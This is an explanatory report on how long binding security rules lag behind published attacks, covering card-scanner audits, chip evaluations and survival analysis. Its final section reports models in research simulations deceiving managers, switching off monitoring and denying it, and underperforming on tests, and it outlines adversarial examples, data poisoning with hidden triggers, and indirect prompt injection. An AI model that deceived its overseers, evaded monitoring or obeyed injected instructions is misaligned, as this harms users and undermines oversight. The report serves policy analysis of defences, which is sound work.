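Thirteen years later, Rahaman and colleagues checked whether the scans worked. They built an online shop from widely used free software and planted 35 flaws in it. Six involved how the shop stored data, such as keeping customers' card security codes, and nobody can detect these flaws from outside. The Council's rules required a merchant to fix 26 of the other 29 before passing.

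The researchers then ordered scans from six companies, as an ordinary customer would. After each scan, they repaired only the flaws the company required them to fix, then ordered another scan, until the shop passed. The last column below shows how many of the 29 detectable flaws remained when the shop received its certificate. This number can exceed the number of flaws the scan missed, because some companies reported flaws without requiring repairs.

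| Scanner | Price | Approved by the Council | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left at certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 (same scanning system) | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

None of the scanners found the cross-site scripting flaw or the two SQL injection flaws, which were in the login forms for customers and administrators. The shop's logs recorded between 24,000 and 147,000 requests per scan, which the researchers attribute to attempts to find such flaws. The best scanner reported SQL injection in a harmless function for choosing a currency. The researchers had to rewrite that function to get the certificate, but they could leave both real SQL injection flaws in place.

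Five of the six companies broke the Council's guidelines by passing a shop despite flaws they had found. Every scanner detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, an automatic failure under the guidelines, but only two companies required the researchers to close it. Rahaman and colleagues point to the incentives, since the merchant chooses and pays the scanning company, and a strict company may lose customers to a lenient one.

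Six scanners are a small sample, since the Council had approved 97 companies by April 2019, and three planted flaws are too few to calculate a detection rate. Still, a login form is one of the first places an attacker would try. The researchers also ran four general website scanners, and only one, a free tool called ZAP, found either of the SQL injection flaws. So part of the problem is testing a site from outside, whatever the scan costs. Van Goethem (2015) had reported "a real lack of thoroughness" among companies that check websites and give them a security seal to display.

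According to the researchers, the Council took the findings seriously. It passed the paper to the companies that test scanners for it, and said it regularly warned scanning companies or removed them from its list after complaints. It also agreed that some flaws were hard to find without disturbing live sites.

The researchers then wrote a gentler scanner with 17 checks and ran it in May 2019 on 1,203 websites that accept cards. It found at least one flaw that should have barred certification on 1,031 of them, or 86%. This figure depends heavily on the 760 sites whose pages loaded scripts from other companies without an integrity check, which lets a browser reject altered scripts. The check helps against e-skimming, but its absence is only a missing safeguard, and only one of the six commercial scanners had flagged it. Leaving that item out would lower the share, though not below 43%, because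 520 sites had two or more must-fix flaws.

The survey has two other limits. The researchers only assumed that the sites held certificates, because banks require merchants to pass the scans. They also couldn't test live shops for SQL injection without risking harm, so the survey doesn't show how common that flaw was.

### When auditors follow the text

An auditor who misses nothing can still pass an insecure organisation if the standard is badly written. The US retailer Target passed its PCI DSS audit in September 2013 and had a huge amount of card data stolen that November. Stevens and colleagues cite the case as a reason to ask what could go wrong in an organisation that followed a standard perfectly.

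Researchers examined three standards line by line: the US tax authority's rules for protecting tax records, version 3.2 of PCI DSS, and one of the standards for the North American electric grid. At least three researchers read each standard, and the team discarded any problem they disagreed on, which left 148 problems.

Many of these problems are gaps that a busy organisation could easily exploit. PCI DSS required companies to fix flaws found in penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, but set no deadline. It also required some extra audit checks only for companies that used a particular safeguard, so a company could avoid the checks by not installing it. The tax rules let technicians restore a backup after an attack without checking whether the attacker had tampered with it. They also required staff to change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write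 them down, so some organisations would have been safer without that rule.

Four outside experts then judged 49 of the problems. They rated a problem "confirmed" if they had seen it cause trouble in practice, and "plausible" if they hadn't seen this but thought it could happen elsewhere.

| Standard | Problems found | Judged by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
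| Tax records | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| PCI DSS | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

The total makes the agreement look more even than it was, because almost all the confirmations concern two of the standards. The experts were volunteers, and PCI DSS and the grid standard had only one expert each. The researchers also chose a disproportionate number of high-risk problems for them to judge. People who work with a standard for a living have reason to defend it, which may have biased the results the other way. Two experts found it hard to judge a standard assuming an organisation did only what it required, and the grid expert said that other documents in the series filled some of the gaps. The study is good evidence that an organisation can comply and still be exposed, but it doesn't measure how many compliant organisations are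 exposed.

Stevens and colleagues struggled to report what they had found. None of the three standards had a channel for reporting security problems, and none was open for public comment at the time. The researchers tried nine times over three months to reach the tax authority and received only automatic replies. The US government's computer emergency team and MITRE, which both handle reports of software flaws, replied that a flaw in a compliance document was outside their scope.

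The Council was more responsive, but the researchers reached it only through one of its member organisations. While drafting version 4, it adopted their recommendation on protecting the network around the card systems, one of several they made. The next revision of the grid standard was years away. Someone who finds a gap in a standard may therefore lose months before a committee hears of it, which adds to the writing lag.

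### One missed flaw or an untested class

Chip evaluations under the Common Criteria are much more thorough than a payment-card scan because specialists attack the product themselves, but they can still miss a flaw for years. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes one such flaw in the encryption software that the German manufacturer Infineon supplies with its security chips. The software had passed about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024. Most were at the highest level of vulnerability assessment, and those for TPMs, the chips that protect a computer's start-up, were one level below.

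The flaw affects ECDSA, a common method for digital signatures. For every signature, the chip picks a new secret number *k*, uses it once and discards it. It publishes the signature as two numbers, *r* and *s*. Anyone who learns *k* can then calculate the chip's permanent key *d*:

*d* = *r*<sup>−1</sup>(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*

Here *h* is the fingerprint of the signed message and *N* is a public constant. While signing, the chip also has to compute the inverse of *k*, and in Infineon's software the time each step took depended on the secret values. Roche held a probe close to the chip and recorded its electromagnetic signals for a few minutes. Roche then needed about a day of computing to recover the key, which was enough to clone a YubiKey, a small device people use to log in to websites. Roche put the cost of the basic equipment at about €10,000.

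The attack needs physical access and a good deal of skill. NinjaLab, Roche's company, still considered it safer to log in with an affected YubiKey than without one.

The protection profile for smart cards had listed leakage through processing time since 2001, and laboratories had to test for it. The evaluators of Infineon's software therefore missed one flaw of a kind they knew about and looked for. When a standard omits a kind of flaw, or names it without a test, as FIPS 140-3 does, laboratories don't have to look for it, and every flaw of that kind can pass.

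The remedy is also different, since EUCLEAK didn't require amending any standard. Roche notified Infineon on 19 April 2024, and the company had a working patch by 26 July. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, Germany's information security agency then issued three new certificates, all numbered 2024, for TPMs with corrected software. The repair and certification took months, while adding a missing class of attack to a standard has usually taken years.

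Even so, 80 misses are unlikely to be bad luck alone. If each evaluation had an independent one-in-ten chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would be 0.9<sup>80</sup>, or about 1 in 4,600. The evaluations were clearly not independent, since they covered the same software in different chips and many were renewals. Evaluators also had little reason to suspect this part of the calculation, even though a test existed for this class of attack. As far as Roche knew, nobody had shown before that this way of computing an inverse could leak a key, and earlier research had described it as safe.

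The payment-card scanning companies tested for SQL injection, as the rules required, and missed both flaws of this kind that were present. The test had existed since 2006 by the definition used to measure the lags, but a merchant who relied on it in 2019 had little protection. A testing lag therefore measures the time until checking could first have helped, and it may not have helped until much later.

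### Known flaws in certified products

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) looked for vulnerabilities in certified products across the whole Common Criteria scheme. It used software to match the products on 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates with the US government's public database of vulnerabilities. It found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates and 274 of the archived ones, about 7% of the total.

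That share is probably too low, because the software could match only 684 of the certificates to any product in the database. Just over half of those 684 had a known vulnerability, but that is probably too high for certified products in general, since a product tends to enter the database when somebody reports a flaw in it. The researchers also checked a sample of 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were right. They left smart cards out of the detailed analysis because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database.

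About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification, so evaluators could not have looked them up. The other 41% were already public, but some of these may be false alarms, because the matching software ignored small differences between versions and might have matched an old flaw to a corrected version. In at least one real case, a manufacturer fixed three vulnerabilities three years after certification that had all been public before it.

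The most common weaknesses were familiar ones, such as failures to check input and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Most of these products were not compromised by a new kind of attack that standards had yet to cover. Open-source software has much the same weaknesses.

Janovsky and colleagues also measured the correlation between the products' assurance levels and their vulnerabilities. The scale runs from −1, where more assurance always goes with fewer or milder flaws, to 1, and 0 means no relationship. Assurance level had almost no relationship with the number of vulnerabilities (−0.02) and a weak negative one with their average severity (−0.28). Stricter evaluation may catch the worst flaws and miss the small ones, or manufacturers may seek high levels mainly for simple products, which have fewer ways to fail badly.

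### What can be said for audits

The same experiments provide some evidence in favour of checking. Before the flawed shop could pass, all six scanners had, directly or indirectly, forced the researchers to remove three flaws: a database administrator's account without a password, folders that anyone could browse, and a risky debugging feature. When Rahaman and colleagues surveyed 1,203 live sites, they found the first two flaws on none of them and the third on 43. By contrast, none of the scanners detected that the shop accepted logins over an unencrypted connection, and 169 live sites had the corresponding weakness. One would expect this pattern if merchants fixed what the scans enforced and neglected the rest, but it isn't proof, because accounts without passwords may have been rare before anybody scanned for them.

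Scans also check for many routine problems that have little to do with new attacks. The Council's 2006 rules required them to look for missing security updates, factory-set accounts and back doors. An attacker who finds one of these doesn't need a more sophisticated method.

Organisations also fix problems because an audit is coming. An assessor told Stevens and colleagues that companies typically put one or two full-time employees on repairs for 30 to 40 days before a PCI DSS inspection. New York City's compliance team spent about four months preparing for an inspection of its tax records. Much of this work is last-minute, and some organisations become lax again afterwards. But the repairs are real, and a count of the flaws auditors overlook doesn't include them.

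An editor at the security training organisation SANS argued that PCI DSS audits were widely seen as much more effective than audits under looser standards, because PCI DSS focuses on attacks that criminals actually use. This is an informed opinion, and it fits the general argument for naming classes of attack in a standard.

None of these studies compares certified organisations with similar ones that nobody had checked. If 86% of scanned shops had a serious flaw, the share among unscanned shops might have been 99%, which would mean the scans did some good, or it might also have been 86%. The card companies could test whether audits help by comparing merchants just above the transaction threshold for a compulsory on-site audit with those just below it. The two groups should be very similar, and the card companies know which merchants have lost card data.

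## What do the measured delays add up to, and how far can they be trusted?

In just over half of the cases so far, a binding rule against an attack took effect within about nine years of the attack's publication. That figure hardly changes when the delay is measured from other starting dates, but it could change a lot if different cases were chosen, because there are only fifteen and six come from the same payment-card standard.

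### The fifteen cases together

Each row below covers one attack under one set of rules, so default passwords have three rows and cars have two. Lags are in years. A plus sign marks a censored case, which is one still unfinished when the count stops. The count stops in July 2024 for American cars, which still had no federal rule on hacking at that point, and in December 2026 for the other unfinished cases.

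| Attack and rules | Recognition date | Written requirement | Compliance deadline | Working test | Writing lag | Binding lag | Testing lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection, cards | Dec 1998 | Dec 2004 | Jun 2005 | Sep 2006 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| Cross-site scripting, cards | Feb 2000 | Dec 2004 | Jun 2005 | Sep 2006 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| WEP, cards | Aug 2001 | Oct 2008 | Jun 2010 | Jun 2010 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
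| TLS 1.0, cards | Sep 2011 | Apr 2015 | Jun 2018 | Jun 2018 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| SSL 3.0, cards | Oct 2014 | Apr 2015 | Jun 2018 | Jun 2018 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| E-skimming, cards | Oct 2016 | Mar 2022 | Mar 2025 | Mar 2025 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| SHA-1 signatures, US agencies | Feb 2005 | Mar 2006 | Dec 2013 | Dec 2013 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Timing attacks, US agencies | Aug 1996 | Mar 2019 | none | none | 22.6 | 30+ | 30+ |
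| Power analysis, US agencies | Aug 1999 | Mar 2019 | none | none | 19.6 | 27+ | 27+ |
| Cars, EU | May 2010 | Jun 2020 | Jul 2024 | unclear | 10.1 | 14.1 | – |
| Cars, US | May 2010 | none | none | none | 14.1+ | 14.1+ | 14.1+ |
| Medical devices, US | May 2008 | Dec 2022 | Mar 2023 | unclear | 14.6 | 14.9 | – |
| Default passwords, California | Sep 2016 | Sep 2018 | Jan 2020 | unclear | 2.0 | 3.3 | – |
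| Default passwords, UK | Sep 2016 | Sep 2023 | Apr 2024 | unclear | 7.0 | 7.6 | – |
| Default passwords, EU | Sep 2016 | Oct 2024 | Dec 2027 (planned) | none | 8.1 | 10.2+ | 10.2+ |

The testing dates are the weakest part of the table. *PCI DSS Requirements and Security Assessment Procedures* (2009), from the PCI Security Standards Council, gives auditors a procedure for checking every clause. The table therefore dates the tests for WEP, SSL, TLS 1.0 and e-skimming from the day an auditor could first fail a merchant. This dating is generous, because the procedure for wireless networks told auditors to verify "industry best practices" and didn't mention WEP. The SHA-1 date assumes that a laboratory can tell which hash function a product uses, which is easy to do.

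The two chip attacks have no test, even though laboratories do some work on them. atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements* (2020) lists four laboratory tasks on non-invasive security at level 3, out of 480 in all. As long as the list of approved metrics is empty, a chip cannot fail any of the four for leaking its key. Four other rows list no testing lag because it is unclear whether the regulator has an agreed test for those attacks.

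The median here is the time by which at least half of the cases had reached the stage.

| | Cases | Median | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing lag | 15 | 7.0 years | 0.5 (SSL 3.0) | 22.6 (timing attacks) |
| Binding lag | 15 | 8.9 years | 3.3 (passwords, California) | more than 30 (timing attacks) |
| Testing lag | 11 | 8.9 years | 3.7 (SSL 3.0) | more than 30 (timing attacks) |

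The median delay for testing depends on the four missing rows. If regulators could test for those attacks from the deadline onwards, the median stays at 8.9 years. If regulators still can't test for them, more than half of the fifteen cases have no test, and the median can't be calculated yet.

A quickly written rule did not necessarily take effect quickly. In the eleven cases whose deadline has passed, the time between the rule's text and its deadline ranged from three months (medical devices) to almost eight years (SHA-1).

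### Counting the cases that are still waiting

Four of the fifteen cases have no binding lag yet. The median of the other eleven is 7.6 years, which is too low as an estimate for all fifteen because each of the four had already run for more than ten years, longer than nine of the eleven finished cases.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends and some patients are still alive. They usually solve it with the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. The method also works for events other than death. *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* gives leaving hospital and relapsing into smoking as examples, and notes that researchers outside medicine use the method too. Here the event is a compliance deadline, and "survival" means that a case has not yet reached one.

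The estimate is the share of cases still waiting after each length of time. As D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, explain, it comes from multiplying a series of smaller shares, one for each time at which an event occurs:

*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over all event times up to *t*

At each event time, *n* is the number of cases still waiting just before it, and *d* is the number that reach their deadline then. A censored case counts in *n* until observation of it ends, and never counts in *d*. The calculation therefore includes the fact that the case waited at least that long.

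| Years since recognition | Still waiting just before (*n*) | Deadlines reached (*d*) | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 15 | 1 | 93% |
| 3.7 | 14 | 1 | 87% |
| 5.4 | 13 | 1 | 80% |
| 6.5 | 12 | 1 | 73% |
| 6.8 | 11 | 1 | 67% |
| 7.6 | 10 | 1 | 60% |
| 8.5 | 9 | 1 | 53% |
| 8.9 | 8 | 2 | 40% |
| 14.1 | 5 | 1 | 32% |
| 14.9 | 3 | 1 | 21% |

Up to 8.9 years the share is a simple count, and the 40% is six cases out of fifteen. The European password rule drops out at 10.2 years, leaving five cases. One of them, the European car rule, reaches its deadline at 14.1 years, so the share falls to 40% × 4/5 = 32%. American cars drop out at the same point, leaving three cases, and the medical rule then lowers the share to 32% × 2/3 = 21%. After that only the two chip attacks are left, and the estimate stays at 21% for the rest of the observed period.

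The share of cases still waiting first falls below half at 8.9 years, which is the median in the summary table. Dropping the unfinished cases shortens the median by only 1.3 years, but it makes long waits look much rarer. Among the eleven finished cases, 18% took more than ten years and none took more than fifteen. The Kaplan–Meier estimates, which include the unfinished cases, are 40% and 21%.

D'Arrigo and colleagues list three assumptions behind the method, and the cases in this table fit none of them well. The first is that censoring is unrelated to the outcome, but the European password rule already has a date in December 2027, which the estimate ignores. If that date holds, the final share will be 18% instead of 21%. The second is that cases that started early and late have the same prospects, which is doubtful for attacks published twenty years apart. The third is that dates are exact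 to the day, but several here are exact only to the month. This last problem is minor, since a few weeks hardly matter in a wait of nine years.

The small number of cases matters more. The estimate that 40% of attacks were not yet covered by a standard after ten years has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, by the usual variance formula. The true share for attacks of this kind could be anywhere from 15% to 65%, and even that range assumes that the fifteen cases are independent.

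### Did it help to have a rulebook already?

Nine rows cover the card standard or NIST's cryptography rules, which already existed or were being set up when the attack appeared. The other six, for cars, medical devices and passwords, needed a first cybersecurity rule, and most also needed a new law. The median writing lag is 5.5 years for the first group and 8.1 for the second. The median binding lag is 8.5 years for the first group and 14.1 for the second.

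The evidence for this apparent advantage of existing rulebooks is weak. California had no earlier rule on passwords and still had the shortest binding lag, while the longest waits are under a federal standard that is decades old. A log-rank test, the usual way to compare two Kaplan–Meier curves, calculates how many deadlines each group would have reached by now if the groups did not differ. For the six cases without a rulebook, the expected number is 4.9 and the actual number is 4, a gap that chance could easily produce.

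An existing rulebook probably makes a new rule easier to write, because there is already a document to add a clause to. But fifteen cases are too few to confirm this.

### Other dates and fewer independent cases

Several delays could reasonably be counted from a different date. Counting e-skimming from the British Airways theft, TLS 1.0 from POODLE and cars from the wireless attacks of August 2011 shortens four rows but leaves the medians at 7.0 years for writing a requirement and 8.9 for making it binding. If the 2004 conditional clause also counts as the written requirement on WEP, the medians fall to 6.0 and 7.6. In the other direction, counting default passwords from the 2013 internet survey lengthens three rows and gives medians of 7.2 and 8.9. The medians move little because they depend only on the cases in the middle.

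Counting from the first serious harm would change the lags far more. Two would be negative, because the clause on SQL injection was already in force when criminals began using the attack on a large scale, and federal agencies had to stop signing with SHA-1 three years before anyone produced a collision. For cars and pacemakers there may be no such harm to count from, because the known attacks were demonstrations by researchers. A binding lag of nine years therefore means that anyone who had read the research had nine years to use the attack before a rule required protection, not that theft or injury went on for nine years.

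The medians are much less stable when related cases count as one. Six rows come from the card standard, but they involve only four decisions, because SQL injection and cross-site scripting were added on the same day and SSL and TLS 1.0 were removed together. A committee that revises its document every two years will produce similar delays each time, so the sixth card case adds much less information than the first. Replacing the six rows with a single row at their median of 6.5 years leaves ten cases and raises the median binding lag from 8.9 to 14.1 years.

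Merging all the related cases leaves six families, with binding lags of 6.5 years for cards, 7.6 for passwords, 8.9 for SHA-1, 14.1 for cars, 14.9 for medical devices and more than 27 for attacks on chips. The median lies between 8.9 and 14.1 years, and there is no good reason to prefer any particular number in that range. "About nine years" is therefore the lower end of what these cases suggest for a typical industry.

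### Attacks missing from the table

All the attacks in the table became well known, and someone eventually wrote a rule for all but one of the rows. Attacks that never entered a standard are easy to overlook because there is no clause to put a date on. If the table also included four equally serious attacks that still had no binding rule after fifteen years, the median binding lag would rise to 14.1 years. With eight such attacks, more than half of all the cases would still lack a binding rule, so the median could not be calculated.

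Some of the missing cases would make the typical delay shorter. Since 2008, a note beside the card standard's list of web flaws has required merchants to use the current version of OWASP's guide if OWASP updates it. The standard can therefore cover a flaw within months of OWASP adding it, without a new clause. These changes go unreported, whereas slow cases such as WEP attract lawsuits and newspaper coverage, which makes them easier to find and date.

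Cross-site request forgery is a less famous attack, so it provides a small check on this. A malicious page makes the visitor's browser send a command, such as a change of address, to another site where the visitor is logged in. Peter Watkins named the attack on a security mailing list in June 2001. The 2006 version of the *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* didn't include it, but version 1.2 did in October 2008. The writing lag is 7.3 years, close to the median of 7.0, though this is one more case from the card standard.

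The delays also measure only the time until a rule first appears, so they don't show whether it was later dropped. The card standard listed buffer overflows in 2004, omitted them in 2009 and restored them in the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Requirements and Security Assessment Procedures* (2010). The omission may have been sensible, because the 2009 list applied only to web applications, where this flaw is less common.

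A better study would choose its cases before knowing how they ended. It could take every attack method presented at the main security conferences in, say, 2005, discard those that specialists at the time thought harmless, and record when, if ever, each standard on a fixed list came to cover the rest. Most of the work would be showing that a standard does not cover a particular attack.

None of the fifteen attacks got a binding rule within three years of publication. If the cases were independent and 18% of attacks got a rule that fast, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of finding none among fifteen. If the cases count as only six independent families, the share that gives the same chance is 39%. Binding rules within three years have therefore probably been the exception in these industries, though perhaps not a rare one.

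### An earlier measurement, from patents

*Reaction to New Security Threat Class* (Elovici and Rokach, 2014) is the closest earlier attempt at such a measurement, though it timed the reaction of researchers and industry instead of regulators. Elovici and Rokach searched eleven databases for the names of five kinds of threat and recorded when each name first appeared in a magazine article, a scientific paper and a patent application. The five were SQL injection, phishing (emails that trick people into giving away passwords), botnets (groups of hijacked computers under one attacker's control), distributed denial of service (flooding a website from many computers at once) and advanced persistent threats (long, well-funded campaigns against one target).

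They concluded that systems may lack good protection for "at least two to three years" after the definition of a new threat. In the abstract this became a window of approximately two to three years with no effective product. Their own dates suggest a longer one:

| Threat | First reported | First patent application | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced persistent threats | 2006 | 2008 | 2 |
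| Botnets | 1999 | 2004 | 5 |
| Distributed denial of service | 1999 | 2001 | 2 |
| Phishing | 1987 | 2004 | 17 |
| SQL injection | 1998 | 2004 | 6 |

The median gap is five years. Elovici and Rokach assume that a product takes at least another year after the patent application, so the typical window would be six years or more. The most likely explanation for the abstract's lower figure is that they added that year to the shortest gaps in the table, which are two years. Three years is a fair minimum, but the abstract omits "at least" and presents it as an estimate.

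The dates for phishing are also inconsistent. The table uses 1987, citing a conference paper about hackers' methods, while the text assumes that the first incident was in 1996, when the word appeared in a hackers' newsgroup. The gap is seventeen years from 1987 and eight from 1996, and neither fits the text's statement that industry took between one and six years. The text also dates the first SQL injection incident to 1996, although its source for this is the Phrack article of December 1998. These inconsistencies matter less than they might because the median is five years whichever dates one uses.

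The bigger weakness is using patents as evidence of defences. An application shows that somebody wanted to own an idea, but the idea may not work or may never be sold. Good defences also exist without patents. Programmers could prevent SQL injection from the day the Phrack article appeared, six years before the first patent. A keyword search also misses any patent that describes a defence without using the attack's usual name.

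Three of the five threats have their first patent application in 2004, although their starting dates lie up to twelve years apart. If industry were reacting to each threat in turn, the applications should be more spread out. Something else may explain the cluster, such as a growing market for security products around 2004 or a change in what the databases held. Almost all the patents came from Google Scholar, which supplied 7,160 of the 7,175 records before duplicates were removed.

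Only SQL injection appears in both this study and the table of rules, and its first patent application dates from the same year as the card standard's clause. The study therefore cannot show whether products usually come before rules. It also has its own selection problem, because Elovici and Rokach picked threats with famous names, and all of those threats had patents by the time they looked.

### Delays in workplace safety rules

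Workplace safety provides a much larger sample. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined all 58 major standards that the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, completed between 1981 and 2010. According to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), they took an average of seven years and nine months, with a range of 15 months to about 19 years.

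OSHA's 93 months is close to the median writing lag of seven years for attacks on computers, but the two are counted from different points. GAO counted from OSHA's first public announcement that it was working on a standard, while the lags above start when the danger became public. The difference is large for silica dust, which causes lung disease. OSHA officials told GAO that they had been working on a silica standard since 1997, a wait of 15 years by 2012. Claims Journal's *Critics Say OSHA Takes Too Long on Safety Rules* (2012) reports that the agency had studied the danger since 1974, which makes the wait 38 years. OSHA's delays would be longer than 93 months if they were counted the same way as the security lags.

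GAO's average also leaves out unfinished work, including the silica standard and two others that OSHA had begun by 2003. Adding those three, each counted by the time it had taken as of 2012, would raise the average only to about 96 months, because the average already covers 58 finished standards. Leaving out unfinished cases distorts the security table much more, since they make up four of its fifteen cases.

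On average, 54 of the 93 months passed before OSHA published a proposal. Most of the wait for the security laws likewise came before anyone introduced a bill. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the standards, and these took 55 months on average, against roughly 100 for the rest. The timetables may not explain the whole difference, because Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures.

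The average time OSHA took to issue a standard rose from 70 months for standards completed in the 1980s to 118 months in the 1990s, then fell to 91 months in the 2000s. People GAO interviewed attributed the delays to extra procedural requirements, shifting priorities and demanding courts. One decade's average would have been a poor forecast for the next, even though the agency and its basic law stayed the same.

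## How far have AI attacks and dangerous AI behaviour got into binding rules?

None of the main AI laws in Europe or America yet requires anyone to defend against a named attack on AI systems, although researchers described two of the three attacks covered here more than twelve years ago. Lawmakers have responded faster to misbehaviour by the models themselves. The first solid evidence of it dates from late 2023, and a California law covering part of the problem took effect in January 2026.

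### Altered inputs, poisoned data and injected instructions

An image classifier is a program that turns the pixels of a picture into a score for each possible label. In December 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to see could make such a program choose the wrong label. A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published a quick way to calculate the changes:

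*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub>*L*)

Here *x* is the original picture and *L* measures how far the program's answer is from the correct one. The gradient ∇<sub>*x*</sub>*L* shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would make the answer worse. The attacker changes every pixel by the same tiny amount *ε* in the direction that makes the answer worse. One change has almost no effect, but a picture has many thousands of pixels and the effects add up. In the best-known example, a program labelled a picture a panda with 58% confidence and the altered version a gibbon with 99% confidence. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. December 2013 is a cautious recognition date, since others had fooled spam filters with altered messages about a decade earlier.

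In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds bad examples to the training data so that the program learns the wrong lesson. In June 2012 Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov tested this on a program that told handwritten digits apart. One carefully chosen example raised its error rate from 5% or less to 15% or more. Later researchers planted hidden triggers, so that a model behaves normally until a particular sticker or phrase appears in its input. June 2012 is again a cautious date, because Nelson and others had already poisoned a spam filter in 2008.

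Prompt injection is much newer. Developers steer a language model with written instructions, which the model receives in the same stream as the text it has to work on. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that a user could make a model abandon a translation task by telling it to ignore its instructions. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack on 12 September, by analogy with SQL injection. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues extended it to text the user never sees, such as a sentence hidden on a web page. If an assistant reads that page and can also send email, the hidden sentence may get it to forward the user's private messages.

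Prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection. A programmer can prevent SQL injection by sending the database the command and the customer's input separately, but language models have no equally reliable way to keep instructions apart from data. In 2004 the card companies could require a known fix, whereas a rule on prompt injection would have to require measures that only reduce the risk, so somebody would have to decide how much reduction is enough.

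### When the model itself misbehaves

The second group of dangers can arise without an outside attacker. A model may deceive its users or developers, perform differently during testing, or act against its instructions.

In November 2023 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models, reported a simulation in which GPT-4 managed a share portfolio. The model traded on an inside tip, although it had been told that management disapproved of this, and then hid the reason for the trade from its manager. November 2023 is therefore the date used here for both deceiving users and acting against instructions. In December 2024 Apollo reported that several newer models had tried to switch off monitoring in simulated workplaces, and that some denied it when questioned. Some models also did worse on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would make their developers remove some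 of their abilities. December 2024 is therefore the date for deceiving developers and for performing differently under test.

These recognition dates are less certain than those for attacks. The researchers designed the situations to find out whether models could behave this way, so the results don't show how often it happens in normal use. The behaviour also varies from one model to the next, whereas a vulnerability class has a method that works on many products. But a developer who read either report could have started building tests and safeguards, which is what a recognition date requires.

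### Guidance from 2019 to 2026

NIST, the American standards institute, published its first taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as a draft in October 2019, about six years after the paper on adversarial examples and seven after the one on poisoning. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still reviewing comments on the draft in December 2020. A new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), came out in March 2023 and was open for comment until the end of September. The final version, which included prompt injection, came out in January 2024, more than four years after the first draft.

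The next edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), followed in March 2025. Hamin and four co-authors (2026) released the latest draft on 9 November 2026, and anyone can comment on it until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and has a separate index of those attacks. NIST intends the taxonomy to give later standards a common language, so even the finished edition will not be binding. A companion document, NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), was at an even earlier stage in December 2025, when NIST released a preliminary draft ahead of the first full public draft.

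OWASP, the volunteer group whose list of web flaws the card companies copied, was quicker. In August 2023, eleven months after Willison named prompt injection, it published a list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, with prompt injection first. The card companies had turned OWASP's first web list into contract terms in less than two years, but none of the laws described below has adopted the first language-model list more than three years after it was published.

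The third edition appeared on 4 August 2026 and still ranks prompt injection first. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked the risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says companies put so much effort into fighting the attack that few clean cases reach a public database. This is plausible, and victims may also fail to notice that a hidden instruction caused the damage. But the count would also be low if specialists overrated the danger, and the ranking depends on their opinions. A committee that waits for recorded incidents before it writes a rule would have little reason to write one for prompt injection.

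OWASP accepts that there is no complete fix, so it advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and therefore limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third in the same edition.

Britain followed the route it had taken with default passwords. In January 2025 the government published a voluntary code of practice with thirteen principles for the cyber security of AI. The code mentions data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as risks specific to AI. ETSI, the European standards body, turned it into a specification in April 2025 and into a full European standard, EN 304 223, around the end of that year. Going from code to European standard took about a year, compared with twenty months for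 the password code. The standard is still voluntary, and no British law yet requires anyone to follow it.

### A doubtful attempt to score the gaps

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) tried to measure how well voluntary AI frameworks protect against attacks. It covered NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit from the British data protection regulator, and ALTAI, a European self-assessment list. It adapted the line-by-line method that Stevens and colleagues had used on PCI DSS and other standards. Five researchers looked for recommendations that could weaken security if an organisation followed them as written, and four outside experts judged a selection.

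They reported 136 concerns, many about vague wording. The British toolkit, for instance, recommends "appropriate" technical measures against bias without giving enough detail to act on. It also suggests, but doesn't require, that organisations map how data flows through their systems.

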